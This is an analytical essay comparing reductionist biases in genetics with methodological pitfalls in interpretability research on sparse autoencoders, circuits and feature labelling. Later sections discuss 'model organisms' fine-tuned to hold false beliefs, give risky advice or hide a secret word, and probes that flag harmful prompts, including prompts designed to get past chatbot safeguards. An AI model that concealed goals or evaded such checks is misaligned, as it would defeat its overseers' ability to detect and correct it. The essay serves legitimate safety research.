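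Nevertheless, the simple one gene–one enzyme hypothesis was fruitful. The biologist E. B. Wilson had been more cautious in 1925, writing that all the hereditary material of the egg takes part, directly or indirectly, in producing every character. Horowitz calls this correct in an obvious and not very interesting sense, but altogether wrong in a more important one. He says such musings faded once the *Neurospora* work had supplied clear evidence of a one-to-one relation between genes and enzymes. But Strauss (2016), in *Biochemical Genetics and Molecular Biology*, argues that people misunderstand the work when they value it mainly as support for the hypothesis, and that much of its value lay in providing a general method. Researchers could use the mutants to work out the order of steps in a chemical pathway even if some genes had several functions.

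Morgan's group avoided this mistake (item 15) from the start. In 1916 Morgan insisted that when geneticists call a character the product of a gene, they mean only that it is the gene's most conspicuous effect, since any gene may visibly affect several parts of the body. The white-eye gene, for example, got its name because Morgan noticed the eyes first. Wimsatt thinks Morgan's group was more careful about this than many present-day geneticists who announce the discovery of "the gene for" some trait.

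### One level for everything

The success of genetics made it tempting to treat the gene as the level to which every other description must refer (item 4). Wimsatt's example is the human genome project, which he calls an attempt at "level completion". A complete list of genes would be a great help, but like a complete list of the amplifiers and their gains, it would not let one calculate the output without knowing the circuit.

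In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, Wimsatt claims that he could have predicted the genome project's course from its method. Researchers know a good set of parts early on, but not how the parts interact, so they treat the interactions as simple and promise too much. They then have to widen the work. The genome project's researchers added comparisons with other species and studies of how genes act in development and physiology. Their claims became more modest, and their explanations depended more on context. Wimsatt expects any successful reductionist programme in the empirical sciences to go the same way. The account is plausible, but he published it after most of these changes had happened. He also admits that large promises served political purposes, which would produce the same pattern without any bias in the method.

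### Labels from the strongest activations

Interpretability researchers usually learn what a neuron or feature responds to by running a model on a large body of text and reading the passages that activate it most strongly. If those passages are all about basketball, the researchers label it "basketball". Like the name of Morgan's white-eye gene, the label describes the most conspicuous effect, and it is based on only one environment, the chosen body of text.

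*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that a neuron can appear to represent one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in each of four datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books. They found the same problem with directions in the activations that combined several neurons. They attributed this to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the narrow range of possible English sentences in any common dataset, and recommended testing each label on several datasets.

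Suppose a neuron's activation rises by the same amount in passages about sport and passages about law. A researcher who studies it in a collection of sports reports finds that all its strongest activations come from sport, and labels it "sport". Another researcher, using a collection of court judgments, labels it "law". Each label fits the evidence that researcher had, but would be wrong to use outside the collection it came from.

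Attempts to automate the labelling showed that a short description rarely fits a neuron. OpenAI researchers reported in 2023 that they had used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and then to predict each neuron's activity from its explanation. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. Some of the low scores probably came from poor explanations of neurons that do have a single function.

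In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point to a related confusion. Researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, and for the property of the input that it represents, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. A researcher can identify a vehicle exactly and still be wrong about its content.

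### Splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to solve the problem of neurons with several functions. Their features are easier to label than neurons, but which features a researcher gets depends on choices made in training the autoencoder.

The size of the dictionary is one such choice. When Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 512 features on a small language model, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, three did. One responded mainly to letters in such strings, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. This effect, called feature splitting, leaves it unclear whether the model has one part for base64 or three. A researcher who thinks it has one might call the three features redundant, while a researcher who thinks it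 has three might call the single feature a blurred average. Most people also wouldn't have thought of the third feature's category, since a person can't tell by looking at a base64 string whether it encodes text.

Splitting leaves the general feature intact in the smaller dictionary, whereas absorption leaves gaps in a general feature that looks intact. Chanin and colleagues described absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using features for the first letter of a word. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with S but stayed inactive on "short". Another feature, specific to "short", also carried the first-letter information. They found absorption in every language-model sparse autoencoder they tested, and concluded that changing an autoencoder's size or how many features it may use at once would not be enough to remove it.

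Training favours absorption because it penalises a sparse autoencoder for using many features at once. Suppose a text contains 1,000 words beginning with S, of which 50 are "short". If one feature is active on every S word and another on every "short", the two are active 1,000 + 50 = 1,050 times in total. If the "short" feature also represents the first letter, the letter feature can stay inactive on "short", and the total falls to 950 + 50 = 1,000. The autoencoder reproduces the model's activations equally well in both cases, so it learns the second arrangement.

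The label "begins with S" is then right for 95% of the relevant words and always wrong for one word. A researcher who read only the strongest activations would be very unlikely to notice these exceptions, because a missing activation never appears in the list. If an explanation of how the model spells "short" contained no feature for the letter S, the researcher might conclude that the model does not use the first letter.

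### Training data and random seeds

The features also depend on which text researchers choose to train the autoencoder on. A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training assigns them to the patterns that reduce its error most. Suppose a pattern occurs 1,000 times per million tokens in chatbot conversations but once per million tokens on ordinary web pages, and a feature for it would reduce error by 2 units each time. The feature would reduce error by 2,000 units per million tokens of conversation but by only 2 on web pages, where training would use it for another pattern instead.

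In 2024 Kissane and colleagues found such a case in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Other researchers had shown that a single direction in the activations of such models largely controls whether they refuse a request. Sparse autoencoders trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, did poorly at expressing this direction as a sum of a few interpretable features. Autoencoders trained on real conversations with chatbots did much better. Someone who had used only the autoencoders trained on the Pile might have decided that refusal in this model was spread over many unrelated features, when that result came from the choice of training data.

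Even when trained on the same data, sparse autoencoders can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed, a number that sets the random values training starts from. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the effect in three language models and with several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders of an older design agreed more than those of a newer one, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. They concluded that researchers should treat such features as a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

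Other results from 2025 are more encouraging. Song and colleagues matched each feature from one training run with its closest counterpart from another. The average similarity of the pairs was 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on a language model's activations, where 1 would mean identical features. This average is not directly comparable to the earlier 30%, which is a share of features. Song and colleagues argued that researchers should make such agreement a goal. Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption with the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which contains small dictionaries within larger ones and requires each to reproduce the activations by itself. A letter feature in a small dictionary therefore has to respond to "short", because that dictionary has no separate feature for the word. Overall, this design reproduces the activations somewhat less accurately.

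These improvements reduce particular errors. Williams and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 to support the view that dividing a network into interpretable parts is still a core open problem.

### Carrying a label to another prompt

To build an attribution graph, researchers train a transcoder on a large body of text, label its features from the passages that activate them most, and then draw the graph for a single prompt. When they read the graph, they assume that a feature means the same thing on that prompt as in the passages used to label it. This assumption is item 13, and whether it causes an error depends on how much the feature's meaning changes.

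In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one feature is labelled "basketball". The label may be correct when the feature's activation is 20, as it might be in the passages that a researcher read, but on this prompt the activation might be 2. At that level the feature could respond to sport in general, to famous Americans, or to many things with nothing in common. The edge's value is accurate either way, but the researcher's description of the edge may be wrong.

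A test on the prompt itself helps check only part of that sentence. If suppressing the feature makes the model less likely to answer "basketball", the feature contributes to that answer on this prompt. But the result would be the same if the feature represented famous Americans and the model had learned that famous Americans called Jordan play basketball. To check the label, researchers can read passages from similar text in which the feature is about as active as it is on the prompt. They can do little about a pattern that the transcoder never learned, because that pattern has no feature to examine.

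Combining findings from different prompts can also suggest a mechanism that doesn't exist. One graph might suggest that a feature detects names, and another that it feeds into a head that copies them. These may not be two steps of one mechanism, because the feature may feed into that head only on the second kind of prompt, as an amplifier may matter greatly in one branch and little in another. Showing that the two-step mechanism exists would require finding a prompt on which both steps occur and intervening on it.

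### Is there one true decomposition?

Even if researchers removed absorption, trained on every kind of text and obtained the same features from every seed, it would still be unclear whether they had found the model's real parts. Many interpretability researchers write as if such parts exist. Williams and colleagues quote a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves, which describes the goal as finding the "ground truth network features", and a 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, which borrows Plato's image of carving nature at its joints. On this view, feature splitting is a fault in the method, and a better method would settle how many base64 features there are.

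The history of genetics gives this view some support. Wimsatt describes how biologists located Mendel's factors first on chromosomes, then relative to one another, then on visible bands of the chromosomes and finally at particular sites in the DNA. The early maps were wrong in many details, but they were maps of something. Disagreement between training runs is compatible with this too. Suppose a model uses a fixed set of features, all equally easy to find, and each run finds 131,000 of them at random. If 30% of the features from one run also appear in another, the full set contains about

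131,000 / 0.30 ≈ 437,000

features. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from the share of marked animals that they catch again. The calculation assumes a fixed set and so cannot show that one exists, but it does show that researchers need not abandon the idea merely because two runs disagree.

If the set were fixed, though, a larger dictionary should mainly add features that a smaller one had missed. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries contain such additions, but also finer versions of features that smaller ones already had. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the features of another one, which broke down a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. They concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find units that cannot be divided further.

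Williams and colleagues take the other side of the dispute. They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, each with its own mechanisms, and that no level is the only real one. The best description of a network may likewise depend on whether a researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They also think interpretability researchers can reject the charge of reductionism, because researchers can look for mechanisms without treating the lowest level as the most important. This is a good answer to item 4, but it does not help with the other three heuristics, because a researcher who accepts several levels can still mislabel a feature at each of them.

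Wimsatt's view has something in common with theirs. He takes from the biologist Richard Levins a distinction between systems, like amplifier circuits, that engineers compose from parts they can study separately, and systems whose parts evolved together and may not be clearly separable. For the second kind, he thinks researchers may need several decompositions at once. In population genetics, he says, genes, chromosomes, gametes and genotypes are all needed as units, in different combinations for different problems. But he does not think the choice is merely a convention, because researchers can vary their tools and the system separately to find out which of their results come from the tools.

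The dependence on purpose can explain why sparse autoencoder dictionaries of different sizes disagree. Someone who wants to stop a model from writing base64 may need only one feature for it, while someone who wants to know how it predicts the next character may need three. It does not explain why two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed would divide the activations differently. If they do, either the method has missed some of the model's features, or several divisions serve the purpose equally well and the choice between them was arbitrary. Researchers could tell these cases apart by testing whether features found with only one seed still predict the effects of interventions on new text.

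## Choosing organisms, tasks and tools that behave well

Interpretability researchers usually choose networks, tasks and methods that give clear results, because a muddled experiment teaches little. But several items on Wimsatt's list describe how this preference can distort what they find. Researchers may test a theory only under small changes, in the laboratory or on specially bred organisms (item 10), record only what all cases have in common (item 11), or study a system because it behaves regularly (item 12). They may also assume that a perspective that has explained a lot can explain everything (item 19), or choose problems to suit a favourite tool (item 20).

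### The characters Mendel left out

According to Wimsatt, Mendel worked with only 7 of 22 pea characters, choosing ones that were fairly constant and insensitive to the environment so that he could sort his plants reliably. Wimsatt suggests that Mendel probably also screened out, without meaning to, characters that depend on interactions between genes (epistasis).

Suppose a plant has spotted leaves only if it carries at least one working copy of gene A and at least one of gene B. A breeder crosses plants that have one working and one broken copy of each. Three-quarters of the offspring inherit a working copy of A, and three-quarters of those inherit a working copy of B, so the share with spotted leaves is

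3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16

In a variety where every plant has two working copies of B, the same cross for gene A gives 3/4. A breeder who wants characters that behave alike in every variety will drop spotted leaves and so lose the evidence that A depends on B. All the remaining characters will fit the simple rule that one factor determines each.

Wimsatt presents this suggestion as a personal observation and gives no evidence about the characters Mendel left out, so it remains a conjecture. It would be odd to call Mendel's choice a mistake, because he might not have found any rule if he had included characters like the spotted leaves. The choice causes problems when other people forget that he made it. Wimsatt thinks Mendel also preferred characters in which one form completely masks the other, because intermediate hybrids are easy to misclassify. Mendel knew there were exceptions, but the geneticist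 William Bateson later called dominance a law.

A clearer example of item 12 appears in the notes on Wimsatt's work in *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*. Jeffrey Schank found that, in the common Sprague-Dawley strain, rats with regular four-day ovulation cycles were insensitive to the pheromones (chemical signals) of other rats. Suppose 60 rats in a colony of 100 cycle regularly and ignore these signals, while the cycles of the other 40 shift in response. A biologist who selects the 60 because they are easy to study will find that pheromones have no effect on the cycle. This bias toward finding no effect is predictable, because rats live among other rats whose signals vary, so the ones with regular cycles are likely to be the ones that the signals do not disturb. The notes include a guess that biologists chose the strain for its regularity and that the regularity came from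 an inbred defect, but the argument does not depend on either assumption.

Item 10 concerns how far researchers move a system from its usual state. A theorist might show that a population returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance and never learn that a large one would send it to a different equilibrium. Laboratory conditions can similarly limit what researchers learn. According to the notes, treatments that lengthen the lives of sedentary mice, in cages with filtered air and unlimited food, may work less well elsewhere.

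For item 11, Wimsatt cites the biologist Rudolf Raff's point that developmental geneticists study only genes that do not vary within a species, while evolutionary geneticists concentrate on variation within species, which makes their results hard to connect. Interpretability researchers risk a similar problem when they build a circuit from the components that most prompts share. For instance, the shared features that Li and Subramani found did not include the ones that picked out the right name.

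### Why biologists keep using the same fly

Wimsatt sums up item 20 as looking for "the right job for the organism" instead of the right organism for the job. But he also defends the practice. If a tool takes years to master, it is efficient for some researchers to specialise in it and look for problems it can solve. An organism that biologists already know well, such as the fruit fly, is useful for that reason alone. He considers tool-binding a problem only when it leads to other errors, such as explaining everything at one level (item 4) or overlooking the damage an experiment does (item 16).

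Using the same organisms also lets researchers compare their results. The three laboratories that compared mouse behaviour had to test the same inbred strains to discover that their results differed. GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John serve the same purpose in interpretability. With them, researchers can test how a circuit depends on the prompts or the ablation method without first finding a new task and working out how a model does it.

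The defence has a limit in both fields. What biologists learn from flies often holds for mice because both inherited many of the same genes from common ancestors. Language models have no common ancestor in this sense. They share an architecture and much of their training text, which is a reason to expect some similarity, but researchers have to check how much.

### Prompts that the model already gets right

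Researchers often keep only the tasks a model does well. This is reasonable up to a point, since a circuit can hardly explain an ability the model lacks, but some filters go further. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori looked for a circuit that decides whether a short sentence should end in a full stop or a question mark. A sentence stayed in the dataset only if an ordinary model gave the correct mark a probability above 0.3, and above 0.8 when Drori compared only the two marks.

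This filter removes sentences on which the model has low confidence. The circuit Drori found responds to question words such as "do" and "can", and to whether they come before or after the pronoun. The model may recognise questions in general this way, or it may use this cue for "do you like it" and something subtler for "you like it". In the second case, it would probably be less confident about "you like it", and the filter would then discard that sentence. The circuit would score high on the remaining sentences either way.

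Researchers can also select cases after running an experiment. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they present come from that quarter, and they call these cases "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limitations of their tools.

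To see how large such a bias might be, suppose that a model handles 40 of 100 prompts mainly by passing information from feature to feature, and the other 60 mainly by choosing where to attend, which the graphs leave out. If the graphs work for 20 of the 40 and 5 of the 60, then 80% of the successes rely mainly on computation from feature to feature, compared with 40% of all the prompts. A reader who took the published successes as typical would think this kind of computation twice as common as it is.

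One case concerns a rhyming couplet. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line, and suppressing them changed how that line ended. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They point out that the transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan. They therefore present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as estimates of how common they are. Such proof doesn't depend on the method's success rate, but the rate matters a great deal to someone checking a model for dangerous reasoning, because failing to find any could simply mean that the prompt was among the three-quarters on which the method fails. They acknowledge this, and warn that their method would very likely miss important computation.

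### Models trained to be readable

Developers can make a network easier to study, as breeders can with an organism. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections for a researcher to trace.

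They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well when everything else was replaced with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted Python code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (such as neurons) and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. This is a far more complete explanation than anyone has given for the 26 heads in GPT-2 small. However, Gao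 and colleagues chose the three circuits they explained in detail because those circuits seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

The best evidence of what such models reveal about ordinary ones comes from a circuit that counts brackets to tell whether one list lies inside another. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both lists. Two among 40 give 0.05, and it closes only one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this error. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, as one would expect if they count brackets in a similar way, though other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

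They also trained "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers call these results preliminary. They do not expect to train a sparse model that matches the most capable systems, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability.

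Later work supports the claim that sparse models are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models one at a time, but could not do the same for the ordinary models they used for comparison, which included Pythia-70m.

Even for sparse models, a readable circuit may not be the one the model uses. Drori repeated the circuit search on three language tasks and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search also succeeded on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. The search had apparently built the nonsense circuit from parts the model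 used for other things.

Another of Drori's tests shows how item 10 can hide this problem. The model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", referring to the first person. In every sentence that Drori used to find the circuit, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Drori ran the search from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy, but many of these produced a circuit that failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second name alone. Drori concludes that the method of finding circuits is at fault, and that the results are only weak evidence about whether training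 sparse models is worthwhile.

### Models trained to have a known flaw

AI researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" for a language model that they deliberately gave some unusual property, such as a false belief or a tendency to offer dangerous advice. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialised dataset. Since they know which property they added, they can test whether a method finds it.

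Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, asked whether such models are too easy to diagnose. They studied 33 of them, made from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some were trained on false facts, for example about baking cakes. Others were trained to give risky financial advice, express a love of cats, or hide a secret word in a guessing game.

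For each one, the researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the training data. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the texts. When they converted these average differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top words were still relevant to the training topic. When they added the difference to the cake model's activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking.

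They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the training had been for. The agent could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general purpose for 30 of the 33 (91%). An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can do slightly better by always favoring cakes. When they removed this constant bias, the models they examined did worse on their training data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples greatly reduced the traces, though one small model then learned the false facts less well. Training a model on the broader task of holding conversations left few or no traces.

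A detection method that succeeds on 30 of 33 such models may be detecting the narrow training rather than the flaw, and a model that picked up the same flaw during ordinary training might show no such trace. Like the regular rats, these models are unusually simple and unrepresentative cases, though researchers made them that way rather than selecting them. Minder and colleagues would still use model organisms, but recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as the models can take while still learning the intended property.

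### A hammer looking for a nail

Sparse autoencoders became the favourite tool of many interpretability researchers, partly because they seemed to promise an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model represents. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, wrote in a 2025 discussion that many people had hoped they would lead to "enumerative safety", which would depend on having one. Expecting such an account because autoencoders had already found many interpretable features is close to item 19. Feature absorption and splitting had already cast doubt on this expectation, but autoencoders could still be useful without being complete, so several teams compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks.

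In the comparison that drew the most attention, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested two ways to detect prompts in which a user intends harm. The simple method was a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The other was a classifier that used only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers expected the features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the examples.

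The researchers trained linear probes and classifiers based on autoencoder features to detect harmful prompts. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing, some of which used different tricks to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers based on a single feature did worse, even after the team retrained the autoencoders on chatbot conversations. Using five or more features closed most of the gap on familiar prompts, but the scores of these classifiers fell more than the probe's on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected.

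Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the methods on a wide range of datasets. Autoencoder features sometimes won on a particular dataset, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team reports that the autoencoders repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. Tool-binding can produce such false successes because people who have spent months on one tool have little reason to spend as long improving its rival.

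Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that their field had invested somewhat too much in it. They planned instead to study, among other things, model organisms of deception and the differences between models before and after further training. Minder and colleagues, including one of the same researchers, later found that narrow fine-tuning can make such differences deceptively easy to read.

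The team also based its decision on other groups' disappointing results, for example in making models forget information, and on the fact that the few clear successes mostly involved niche or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to judge a tool by looking for tasks that suit it, writing that "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". A single success or failure may reflect the choice of task rather than how useful the tool is in general.

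### Discovery or detection

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these tools are better at suggesting what to look for than at detecting something already specified. In the DeepMind project, for example, the team was examining which features best separated harmful from harmless prompts when it noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. A linear probe could have learned to treat questions as harmless, and the researchers say they might never have noticed. They corrected the data before making the comparison, which probably helped the probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts on which an ordinary probe responded most strongly.

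Marks objected that the comparison did not test what people had hoped for from autoencoders. Even an autoencoder that divided a model's activations perfectly into understandable parts might not help a classifier cope with unfamiliar prompts. He thought researchers had chosen poor tasks. In his view, interpretability is most useful when nobody has the data to separate two explanations of a model's behaviour. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may be relying on gender. If gender predicts profession in every training example, more of the same data will not help. But a researcher who can identify the features for gender can remove them, as Marks and colleagues had done with autoencoder features. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies had since turned out to work well too, so the task had been easier than they thought.

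Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in its own right, so a large gap between the two methods still counts against autoencoders. He agreed that the choice of tasks could be better. Both arguments seem right, because they answer different questions. Someone who needs to flag harmful prompts today should use a probe. Autoencoders may still help people notice things they had not thought to look for, but this is harder to measure because nobody can prepare a labelled test set for it.

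Wimsatt's defence of specialised tools applies to autoencoders. Using them on problems that suit them, such as exploring an unfamiliar dataset, is a reasonable division of labour. Researchers would be wrong, however, to infer from success on those problems that the features are the units in which the model computes.

Evidence from 2026 has weakened that inference further. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a similar test of cross-layer transcoders, which are used to build attribution graphs, on a small network that computes logical functions. If A causes B and B causes C, a cross-layer transcoder can learn to produce B and C separately from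 A. Its outputs are then correct, but the graph leaves out the step from B to C.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of an autoencoder, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. If that holds widely, one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder would no longer apply. Interpretability may still be a reason to train one, since Bricken and colleagues' features were much easier to interpret than neurons.

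By late 2026 it was still unclear whether sparse autoencoders were a good way to generate hypotheses, and the case that they fully account for a model had become much weaker. Some of the evidence against them comes from small artificial systems that researchers designed to have known answers, so it has the limitation described in item 10. Autoencoders might do better or worse on a real language model, but nobody can list such a model's true features, if it has any. Smith and colleagues turned to practical tasks largely for that reason.

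## Checking for bias by shifting boundaries, methods and levels

The true parts of a language model are unknown, but researchers can compare answers that they reach in different ways. Wimsatt's remedies for reductionist bias are ways of making such comparisons. A 1980 passage quoted in *Reductionist research strategies and their biases* names robustness analysis, which compares the results of independent methods, and multi-level analysis, which compares descriptions of the same process at different levels of organisation. In 2006 Wimsatt also recommended redrawing the boundary between system and environment, which he thought might be one of the most fruitful checks.

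### Redrawing the boundary

A researcher can check whether a result depends on the system's boundary by moving something from the environment into the system, letting it vary, and repeating the analysis. If the result stays the same, the narrower boundary was good enough for that question. If it changes, the first result held only for the original boundary.

In Wimsatt's example from population genetics, half the founders of a population have genotype AABB and half have aabb, with the two genes on different chromosomes. Mating is random and no genotype has an advantage. A biologist who takes gene A as the system finds 25% AA, 50% Aa and 25% aa in the next generation and in every generation after that. Gene B gives the same result. The biologist could easily conclude that the population stops changing after one generation.

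The biologist then widens the system to include both genes. The founders' eggs and sperm carry either AB or ab, so 50% of them carry AB. If A and B combined at random, the share would be 25%. The actual share is 37.5% in the next generation and 31.25% in the one after, and its distance from 25% halves each generation. Each single-gene result was correct, but the biologist was wrong to conclude that the population had settled. It is still changing, which matters for any trait that needs both genes, like the spotted leaves described earlier.

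An interpretability researcher can do the same by unfreezing one thing at a time, such as the attention weights, the normalisation or the prompt template. When Kamath and colleagues brought attention inside the boundary, they could explain why the model attended to "Sally". This check works against interface determinism (item 3) and the habit of looking for a mechanism only inside the system (item 5). It can't reveal the influence of anything outside every boundary the researcher tries.

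### Several routes to one result

Robustness analysis comes from the ecologist Richard Levins. His 1966 paper *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* addresses the problem that every workable model of a natural population contains false simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same question with several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share. He called such results robust theorems and summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

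Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to instruments, experiments and the senses, and described it as four steps:

1. Use several independent ways of deriving, detecting or measuring something.
2. Look for what stays the same across the results.
3. Find out over which methods and conditions it stays the same.
4. Explain the cases in which it does not.

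His argument for the procedure uses simple probability. If each step in a chain of reasoning has a probability p of being wrong, a chain of m steps is sound with probability

(1 − p)^m

Ten steps that are each 95% reliable give a conclusion that is only about 60% reliable. An explanation that follows an attribution graph through ten edges has this weakness. Suppose instead that a researcher has m independent arguments for the same conclusion, each with a probability p of failing. They all fail with probability

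p^m

If three independent arguments each fail 40% of the time, all three fail only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. Three weak arguments can therefore be more reliable than one careful argument, as long as they really are independent.

One of Wimsatt's examples shows how hard it is to be sure that a result is robust. Martha McClintock reported in 1971 that the menstrual cycles of 135 women in college dormitories had synchronised into 17 groups, and that the women in each group were those who spent most time together. Wimsatt concluded that one could detect these groups either from the cycles or from friendships. Zhengwei Yang and Jeffrey Schank reported in 2006 that they had followed 186 women in Chinese dormitories for over a year and found no synchrony. They also calculated that the synchrony in McClintock's study was no greater than chance would produce.

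### When every method shares the same mistake

The group-selection models had looked robust too. Wimsatt reports that each of the twelve models Wade reviewed made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and that five of the models made all five. Each assumption on its own made group selection look weaker. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so hostility to it can't explain the pattern, and Wimsatt attributes it to the heuristics they shared. Wade looked for shared assumptions only after his beetle experiments had contradicted the models.

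Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, turned this weakness into a general objection. If all the models share a false assumption, they may agree for that reason alone, and their agreement is then no evidence about nature. Suppose a shared assumption is false with probability q, in which case every method gives the wrong answer. If it is true, each method still has its own probability p of failing. All m methods fail with probability

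q + (1 − q) × p^m

With q and p both at 10%, one method fails 19% of the time and three methods all fail 10.1% of the time. Adding more methods cannot bring the rate at which all of them fail below 10%. If the methods shared no source of failure and each failed 10% of the time, all three would fail only 0.1% of the time.

Levins replied in the same year. According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, he regarded truth as always provisional and was not proposing a method that guarantees true results. He wanted to separate what follows from the models' shared core from what follows from their various simplifications. If every model with that core predicts the same thing, and the simplifications cover all the possibilities, the prediction follows from the core. Biologists still have to test the core by other means. This is a good reply, but it makes robustness analysis a more modest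 tool than Levins's slogan suggests. In the group-selection models, the migrant pool had become part of the core without anyone arguing for it.

In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), the philosopher Michael Weisberg defended the stronger claim that robust theorems are confirmed to some degree even without direct evidence for them. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the practical advice is much the same either way, because both sides need to know which assumptions the models share.

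Wimsatt says in *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error* that independent methods tend to fail under different conditions. A researcher can therefore test for independence by listing the conditions under which each method would give a wrong answer, and counting as one any methods that fail under the same conditions. The next step is to find and change an assumption that all the methods share.

The two attribution methods that Li and Subramani compared, EAP-IG and RelP, found very different circuits for the same task. Agreement between them would have been weak evidence, because both rely on an altered version of each prompt, and a badly chosen alteration would distort both results. A prediction about new inputs, like Gao and colleagues' prediction that long lists would cause errors, adds more evidence because it fails under different conditions.

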